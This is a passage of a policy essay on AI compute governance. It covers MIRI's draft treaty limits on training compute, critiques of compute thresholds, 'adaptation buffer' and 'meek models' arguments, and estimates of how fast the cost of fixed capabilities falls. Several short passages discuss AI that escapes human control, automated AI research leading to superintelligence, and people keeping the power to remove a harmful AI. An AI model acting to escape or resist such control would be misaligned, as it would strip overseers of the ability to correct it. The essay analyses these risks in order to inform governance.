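*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning by setting numerical limits on training. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to show that a particular model was dangerous.

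| Limit | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach it, at the assumed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger training runs need advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No larger post-training runs | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No larger training runs | 730 days |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | n/a |

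MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same four figures. It compares a cluster of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to what a well-funded university lab might have.

Post-training here means any further training of a finished model, including all training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. A limit of 10^23 FLOP prevents these but still allows ordinary fine-tuning of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

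These limits would affect small teams directly. 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million, so a team with $2 million could afford to break the main limit, and one with $20 million could buy about as much compute as GPT-4 took. Neither team would come under California's law. Under MIRI's agreement, their main obstacle would be getting the chips. Finishing a 10^24 FLOP run in a month takes about 390 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, far more than anyone could legally keep outside a monitored facility.

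### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit on clusters is supposed to make an illegal run impractically slow. MIRI says sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would be unprecedentedly long and might lead to detection. The agreement rates an H100 at 990 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives

10^24 / (16 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

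With 16-bit arithmetic, this number assumes that the chips run at full speed the whole time, which real training runs don't achieve. Scher and colleagues get the same number by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, and 50% utilization. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 40% utilization, the run would take about five years in 16-bit arithmetic and two and a half in 8-bit.

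So 730 days is, if anything, a low estimate. The lower limits are easier to break. The same sixteen chips reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days, or about six months at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A small team with $500,000 of hardware could therefore break that limit without owning a cluster that anyone monitors.

Reducing the permitted cluster size would help only if inspectors could find the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that even the limit of sixteen probably can't be monitored reliably.

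### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a dangerous model may already exist by the time its developer finds out. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. More compute also costs more and usually produces a more capable model.

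However, training compute is only a loose guide to capability. Better data, better algorithms, post-training and longer running times can all make a model more capable than others trained with the same compute. Developers and regulators also disagree about which operations to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and therefore considers fixed thresholds shortsighted.

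MIRI answers that compute would track capability better under the agreement than it does today, because the agreement also restricts research into better training methods. A technical body could also revise the limits. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the compute limit only as effective as the restrictions on research.

### Why the limits are below existing models

When MIRI drafted the agreement, people were already using several models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. MIRI didn't consider even the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense.

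Part of the reason for a lower limit is that MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieved with 2025 methods. A limit below the training compute of V3, R1 and gpt-oss-120B would therefore let people match V3 after one year and probably surpass all three after two.

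MIRI also thought that the best models might be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside those companies. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous models, which it hopes are still some way above the best existing ones. But it doesn't know how far above, so it would keep new models below the 2025 frontier as a precaution. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

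Events since then have made it less certain that people can safely keep using existing models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027, based partly on a November 2026 assessment of research automation at Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. These writers all want AI development slowed or stopped, and they choose their evidence accordingly. But if Jurkovic is right, some existing models may already, or may soon, help enough with AI research to meet Barnett's definition. Barnett would let people keep using existing models on the grounds that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. Once that stops being true, limiting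 new training is no longer enough.

### Nobody knows how much compute the dangerous level needs

The biggest problem with using any of these numbers is that, as MIRI says, nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach the dangerous level. Scaling laws predict how well a larger model will guess text it hasn't seen, but someone still has to work out from that score what the model can do in the world. Benchmarks can help only if they reflect real tasks, which is hard to ensure. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement, but the first limit has to be set before then.

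The uncertainty extends to very small amounts of compute. A commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post thought that 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. No limit on training compute could be enforced at that scale, and the commenter concluded that a sensible plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an older scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement wouldn't be robust if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute. The dangerous level may instead require much more compute than any run so far, in which case a limit of 10^24 FLOP would give up years of useful progress for little extra safety.

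MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake hard. Scher and colleagues add that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, far above the risk governments accept in the nuclear industry. Waiting for a clearer warning may not help, because there are no visible "points of no return", according to Barnett. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

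The argument for caution is that people could lose everything if the limit is too high, whereas a limit that is too low would deprive them of benefits they could mostly have later. This is a good reason for a low limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23 or 10^25. The 10% figure is about AI development as a whole, and choosing between 10^24 and 10^25 requires the probability that somebody could train a dangerous model in that range. *Radical Optionality* similarly objects that precaution in general gives little guidance on what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. MIRI calls its numbers a best guess, and describes the main limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

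### Harmless work and different kinds of danger

A low limit also forbids a lot of harmless work. MIRI judged that the 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so an earlier ban at that level would have stopped all of them to prevent a later, dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and try to reduce it. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing models and train anything below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The coalition could also authorize runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

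Another LessWrong reader warned that policymakers might dismiss the proposal because 10^24 is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. MIRI's limit is also stricter because it is a ban, while the existing laws mostly require testing and reports. The reader suspected that lawmakers had set their thresholds according to what was politically feasible. One of the proposal's authors agreed, and said MIRI had focused on safety analysis instead.

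"Dangerous" also covers several levels of capability, which take different amounts of compute to reach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. A single compute limit can't match every level. A specialized biological model the size of AlphaFold, at about 10^20 FLOP, would be below all of MIRI's limits on training, while superintelligence might need more compute than any training run to date.

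Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, even to make new biological weapons, but might not survive AI that escaped human control. They want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because that could lead quickly to superintelligence. Their limit of 10^24 is therefore mainly a guess about automated research and its consequences. Someone more worried about biological weapons would need a separate estimate of the dangerous level, and perhaps a separate limit like the one for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order.

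## The case for preparing for spread instead of holding a line

If the cost of a dangerous capability keeps falling, a legal limit on training has to fall with it, and eventually regulators would have to inspect computers that ordinary people own. Some researchers conclude that governments shouldn't expect to enforce such a limit for long. They assume that any given capability will spread, and want to use the time before then to make it less harmful.

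The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), responds to a proposal that would track chips, secure model parameters and build in safeguards to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Toner thinks chip controls can limit how many companies build frontier models, but can't stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, she argues, inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. Even so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy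 and sometimes military force.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. Preparation works if the defenses are ready before the buffer ends.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Good forecasts let it start earlier. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner argued that work on defenses should begin at that point. Companies can make the buffer end later by keeping their newest models private and delaying the release of open-weight equivalents. Toner supports such restrictions when their purpose is to gain time.

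The buffer ends as soon as the capability becomes available by any route. In the earlier example, a team with $2 million could afford to train the dangerous model after about three and a half years. If a company publishes an equally capable open-weight model after one year, defenders have only that year. Because open release can shorten this interval, which Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period", they would give only trusted researchers the parameters of advanced models. They also want governments to require thorough assessments of what would happen if dangerous capabilities spread.

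### What to do with the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policy for advanced AI acts on the first two steps. The paper calls for more work on the last three, through what it terms avoidance, defense and remedy.

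Suppose terrorists use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements on tracking and prosecuting the attackers. Defense makes it less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software. Remedy limits the damage with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. For biological threats, Toner suggests antivirals that work against many viruses, vaccine production that can expand quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers the list as a sketch. Such measures are attractive because they don't require anyone to find a hidden computing cluster first. A stockpile of masks helps no matter who made the virus or how much compute they used.

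Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to its counterpart in climate policy, which receives about 27% of climate finance while most of the rest goes to cutting emissions. They recommend adaptation as a complement to limits on models but warn that it can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can respond. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years. Kembery suggests in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) that automated AI research could rapidly reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. That would shorten every adaptation buffer.

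The idea got its first real trial in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but withheld it from the public, sharing its hacking ability with defenders through a program called Glasswing. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, suggests that if other companies did the same, the lag of about six months between closed and open models would give defenders time to prepare. It also asks who would count as a defender.

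The early results are discouraging. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) finds that Mythos and other new models have sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair. Software stays open to attack until its flaws are fixed, so better models alone don't make good use of a buffer. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading infrastructure. An article in Lawfare urges the US government to use the time to hire technical staff and build resilience, and expects biological threats to be among the next tests. A few months of results in one field can't show that the approach fails, but they suggest that the slow part is getting organizations to act.

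### The Meek Models argument

Preparation matters more if small teams will eventually have models almost as good as the leaders'. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that they will. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small, fixed budget.

Their argument depends on diminishing returns to compute. They use a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is therefore better when lower. With training compute C in FLOP, the loss is

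L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each one reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a team that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both sides benefit equally. The team's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. Since $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, their equations give these values:

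| Years | Leader's spending per run | Team's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | about $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | about $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after

ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

and then shrinks, although the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. With an older scaling law that has a smaller exponent, the peak comes after about ten years. The last row assumes implausible spending, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes little if the leader's investment stops growing after five years.

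If they are right, the frontier's lead stops growing in any way that matters, and the two measures converge, as they already have for recognizing handwritten digits. Rules that cover only the largest developers would then miss many models of almost the same ability. Gundlach and colleagues call the years when the lead is large a "governance window", when rules can target a few companies and trusted organizations can work out safety procedures.

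In this model, however, the delay gets longer for later capabilities even as the gap shrinks, unless the team can download or distill the leader's work. The team reaches the loss that the leader had in year T after t years, where 3.92^t = 14^T, or about t = 1.93T. It matches the leader's third-year model after 5.8 years and the tenth-year model after more than 19.

### What would prove it wrong

The evidence in the original paper is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models available at a fixed price per word with the best models overall, and found that the gap in their scores on a broad knowledge test had narrowed considerably. But when they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Their scaling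 law describes models that imitate human text, and these other methods can teach a model things the text doesn't contain.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test or the share of chess games won against people. Any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion at chess, even though the best programs may still be improving. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

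One measure without an upper limit is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If a task has n independent steps and the model fails at each with a small probability ε, it completes the task half the time when n is about 0.69/ε. A model that fails at 0.1% of steps therefore completes half of tasks with about 690 steps, while one that fails at 0.01% completes half of those with about 6,900. The second model can do tasks ten times as long, even though the two are almost equally accurate on a single step.

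Time horizons have been growing exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues use these data to project the performance of a model with a fixed budget that matched the frontier at the time of GPT-4. Its time horizon falls further and further behind, but its success rate on tasks of a set length, from four minutes to four hours, eventually catches up after an initial lag. They describe these projections as stylized estimates. The trends of 2026 are therefore compatible with convergence on fixed tasks but count against the idea that cheap models will approach the best ones at everything. Open-weight models often trail the frontier by less than a year, but this is a poor test of the argument because many of their developers have large and growing budgets.

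The evidence against the argument would be clearer if fixed-budget models kept falling behind on a test with a maximum score long after the gap was predicted to peak. Gundlach and colleagues put that peak around 2027 for models with seven billion parameters, so a gap still widening in the early 2030s would be hard to explain. The argument would also fail if shared progress in hardware and methods stopped completely, though a slowdown would only postpone convergence. Until well after the predicted peak, a widening gap doesn't refute the argument, which limits its use for decisions governments have to make now.

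For many dangerous capabilities, the risk depends on whether a model can do a fixed task. Fogelson and colleagues note that most of the harm may become possible once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and further improvement adds less. Other dangers keep growing as models improve, including the number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to adapt to active defenders. A lasting lead at the frontier helps defenders more against these dangers.

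### Why critics distrust compute thresholds

Preparing for spread doesn't require deciding how much compute is dangerous, a question that critics of compute thresholds think has no stable answer. Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, an objection that applies to any fixed threshold. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, adds that compute is a cost. AI companies already want to get the same result with less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow, so a rule for banks above a certain size covers more of them over time.

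Ball rejects both rising and fixed thresholds, because rising ones miss smaller companies that catch up and fixed ones eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would keep reporting requirements at the frontier and otherwise rely on existing law, technical standards and shared practices for testing models.

In a 2025 analysis with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains why total training compute has become harder to interpret. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take 90–99% of the compute. Developers now add reasoning training, which can achieve far more per operation. GPT-4o scored 48% on a difficult science test. OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI guesses is built on GPT-4o, scored 77%, probably with less than 10% more compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics test after additional training that took about a fifth of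 the original compute.

Developers also spend compute in ways that the usual count leaves out, such as training "reward models" to grade another model's answers. Generating artificial text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU's rules count that compute, but President Biden's order didn't. Epoch AI doubts that regular updates to a threshold would solve the problem, because little is known about how these uses of compute combine. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold rules it reviews imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model.

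These criticisms matter most when a threshold decides what people may build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a guide to risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. MIRI's draft agreement would use compute for that purpose. The criticisms matter less if the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter that developers can't easily evade. Epoch AI also sees a role for compute in choosing which models to examine.

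Advocates of preparation also need a filter of this kind, because a buffer is useless until somebody notices it has begun. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies instead of setting a line for each model. That could provide early warning without an exact compute count, but it wouldn't cover small teams.

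### When no preparation is enough

Some capabilities may favor attackers so strongly that no defense can be ready in time. If a cheap model could help an individual design a virus that spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine, a longer buffer might make little difference. Other models may be dangerous because nobody can control them. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to restrict both kinds of model. They want governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare the restrictions in advance, possibly as moratoria on particular areas of research.

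Toner similarly excludes the risk of AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines smarter than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do discuss a gradual loss of control to AI, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions. One of their remedies is to remove a harmful AI from its position, which requires that people still have the power to do so.

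Pilz and colleagues point out that falling costs will let others build an uncontrollable model even if the leading developers recognize theirs as uncontrollable and never deploy it. A joint pause is likely to work only while few developers can build such a model, and a long pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

With these exceptions, the case for preparation applies only to capabilities that people can build a defense against before the buffer ends. For the rest, governments still have to enforce a limit at a fixed dangerous level, which falling costs make difficult. They also have to prepare that limit before they know whether they will need it. Pilz and colleagues say it is hard to predict which capabilities will favor attackers, and once a test has found one, the model already exists and somebody could steal it. Governments would therefore need legal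 powers and a record of where the chips are in advance, so they would have to monitor compute even if they chose preparation.

General-purpose models make the exception larger because the same model might find software flaws, which defenders can learn to fix, and help design viruses, which they may not be able to stop. A limit on training compute can't restrict only one of these abilities. Developers can try to remove specific knowledge from a model, which Bernardi and colleagues note is harder to undo than ordinary safeguards. But a small team training its own model can skip that step. A single capability without a workable defense could therefore justify restricting the whole model, even if society could adapt to everything else it can do.

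## How fast the cost of a fixed capability level falls

Whether governments plan to hold a limit or prepare for spread, the time they have depends mostly on the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed for a given capability level falls. Estimates range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. At the low end, a small cluster would not be able to reach a level that takes one of today's largest training runs until the 2040s. At the high end, it would be able to during 2028. The estimates differ partly because of disagreement about evidence, but more because of disagreement about what to count.

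### Lines and statistical models

The simpler way to measure the catch-up rate is to pick a test score and plot the training compute and release date of each model that reached it with less compute than any before. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the slope of the line through these points gives the rate.

This method takes few assumptions, but it also leaves few data points, so a single odd pair of models can produce an absurd result. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took around a fifth of the compute. A line through them implies that the compute needed for that performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

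The alternative is to fit one statistical model to all the AI models together. In a version that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, capability C depends on training compute F and on b, the quality of the developer's methods and data:

C = k log F + b

With logarithms to base 10, k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Ho and colleagues estimated k from model families, which a developer trains in several sizes using nearly the same methods, and then worked out b for the other models. If b rises by g points a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls each year by a factor of

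10^(g/k)

Suppose b rises by 5 points a year. If tenfold more compute adds 10 points, the compute needed for a fixed capability level falls about 3.2-fold a year. If it adds only 5 points, the compute needed falls tenfold a year. This rate is therefore very sensitive to k, which Ho and colleagues had to estimate from just 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama.

Some statistical models also assume that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is false. A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using roughly a tenth of their compute. Ho acknowledges that this assumption could have made one of his estimates much too high or too low. According to a critique he cites, true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

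The best-known historical estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar figure, about 3.5-fold, by comparing the compute used for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with the length of the tasks they can complete. Neither figure is much use for estimating the savings from reasoning training, which developers began using on a large scale only in late 2024.

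### Scher's estimate

In December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* put the rate much higher. Aaron Scher, who worked on MIRI's draft agreement, drew lines through models released between 2023 and 2025, with a separate line for every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index, which supplied the capability scores, then averaged ten widely used tests. The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database.

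The slopes of the lines varied widely. The compute needed fell about twofold a year at a score of 50 and about 30,000-fold a year at 45. Each line had two to eight models. The median decline was 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to levels with better data, and got 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

The average depends heavily on the line for 45, and falls to about 25-fold when that line is left out and the weights are kept the same. Grok 3 was the first model on that line. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and training methods had not improved that much in a week. Scher found that the line stays very steep even without Grok 3, but the median is still the safer figure.

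Another problem is that the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start from GPT-4, which scored 21.5. It is the first model in the data to pass those scores because Scher lacked either a score or a compute estimate for most earlier models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had already scored 8.3. Because GPT-4's training run was very large, starting from it will exaggerate how quickly the training compute needed to score 5 fell.

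As a check, Scher compared two open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Scher added 10% for later stages:

1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and did better on the tests. Training compute therefore fell elevenfold in that time, a rate of more than 45-fold a year. But Scher chose these models partly because both were among the most efficient of their time, so this rate is possible but may not be typical. The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text when answering the index's questions. At Scher's preferred prices, answering them cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

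After weighing these results against earlier work, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

### The dispute with Shah

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, challenged the method in the comments, first arguing that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach a capability level, the next model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean dropped to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the drop was large for removing only two data points, and he also preferred the median.

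Shah was more troubled by the spread in the results and thought it showed that the method was unreliable. Depending on which compute estimates Scher trusted, individual lines gave rates from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and lines that included Grok 4 gave far higher ones. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in any particular number, but replied that most of the results, even toward the low end, were above the threefold rate Scher had previously believed.

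They also disagreed about how to interpret test scores. Shah pointed out that later developers train more deliberately for the tests, that test questions end up in training data, and that reasoning models get part of their score by using more compute when they answer. Scher accepted the first two points but responded to the third that running costs rarely matter for catastrophic risk because they are small in absolute terms, citing a study in which a model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replied that the models of the time were still far from catastrophic, and that running costs did matter for the hardest useful work they could do.

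In the end, their views were similar. Shah thought threefold was too low. He thought 16- to 26-fold was a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of a given test score falls, though perhaps slightly high.

### Lower estimates

In February 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was that all the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that several methods would all find rapid progress by chance. His 2025 paper with colleagues estimated a sixfold rate from its main statistical model and a tenfold rate from drawing lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad knowledge test. Ho says this comparison, which needs neither a large dataset nor a complicated model,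 implies a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

Ho also sees a problem with his own best guess of a tenfold gain per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would mean about a million-fold gain between them, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Byrnes gives a lower figure for learning algorithms alone. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was a huge improvement, but he thinks other advances in architecture and training methods have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Amodei has guessed at about fourfold a year, which Byrnes suspects involves double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips might see utilization fall from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restore utilization to 60%, the company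 might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain twice. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats better data and distillation as additional savings that he can't put a rate on.

The best-documented low estimate comes from a public contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy at predicting text, as fast as they can, on eight H100 chips. They all use the same data, and each record comes with its code and timings. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), uses these records to estimate progress since GPT-2. The compute needed fell about 30-fold in the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives

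30^(1/7) ≈ 1.6

a year. Gundlach and colleagues had already found almost the same rate, 1.58-fold, in experiments covering 2012 to 2023 at a similar scale. Better data, and better use of it, would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. Some of the contestants' tricks probably don't work in larger models. The contest also can't capture scale-dependent improvements, whose savings appear only in large runs.

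AI now contributes to this research, so the cost may fall faster than it has in the past. In March 2026 Gundlach thought progress on the speedrun had recently sped up. But METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) finds no clear change in the slope of the records for the speedrun or for a similar image-recognition contest, even though both include contributions from language models. METR does see a clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and is puzzled not to see one here. However, the leading companies keep most of their training methods secret, so an acceleration could begin there without showing up in public contests.

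### What the high estimates include

The speedrun doesn't allow contestants to change the data, train a much larger model or have the model reason at length before it answers. Developers who want a high score on a test do all of these things, and this accounts for much of the difference between Gundlach's 1.6-fold figure and Scher's 16-fold figure.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that data is the largest factor. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge quantities of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style multiple-choice questions. Millidge notes that two of the companies that supply AI developers with expert-written examples each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits that he is relying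 on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design separately on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same compute each time, to see whether the change in design or in data matters more.

Gundlach is only partly convinced by Millidge's argument. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model that matched the largest GPT-2 model on a common-sense test using fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web text, compared with about 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 wastefully, repeating the same text many times, so part of the saving came from using data more sensibly. The educational text may also resemble the test. Gundlach finds Millidge's argument more persuasive for specialized tests.

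Targeted training data can raise a model's test score more than its general ability. This matters less when the fixed level is one particular skill, because a team that wanted a model with that skill could target its data in the same way. The high estimates are therefore more reliable for narrow capabilities that somebody can test and write examples for. They probably overstate the rate for broad ones, such as the ability to do AI research without supervision.

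Distillation also lowers the measured compute needed to reach a capability level, because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model and leave out its teacher's. The main statistical analysis in Ho's 2025 paper excluded models known to be distilled, although including them made little difference. Scher included them, reasoning that later developers will use existing models whenever they can. Scher's choice makes sense for the catch-up rate, since the question is how much compute a level takes after somebody else has reached it.

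One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that distillation should reduce costs only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep improving. If one developer distills an older model into 100 billion parameters and another distills a much better one into 40 billion, the two results may score the same. Distillation can therefore keep reducing costs, but only while somebody keeps training better teachers.

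Reasoning at use time is harder to account for. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gave about a tenfold saving in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. A one-time tenfold gain spread over the two and a half years of Scher's data is 2.5-fold a year, and removing it would lower Scher's median to about sixfold a year. This adjustment is crude because the lines for higher scores begin after reasoning models had appeared, but it suggests that part of the measured rate came from a change developers can't repeat. Reasoning also moved some of the computation from training to use, as the two Qwen models show.

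### Two forecasts for September 2026

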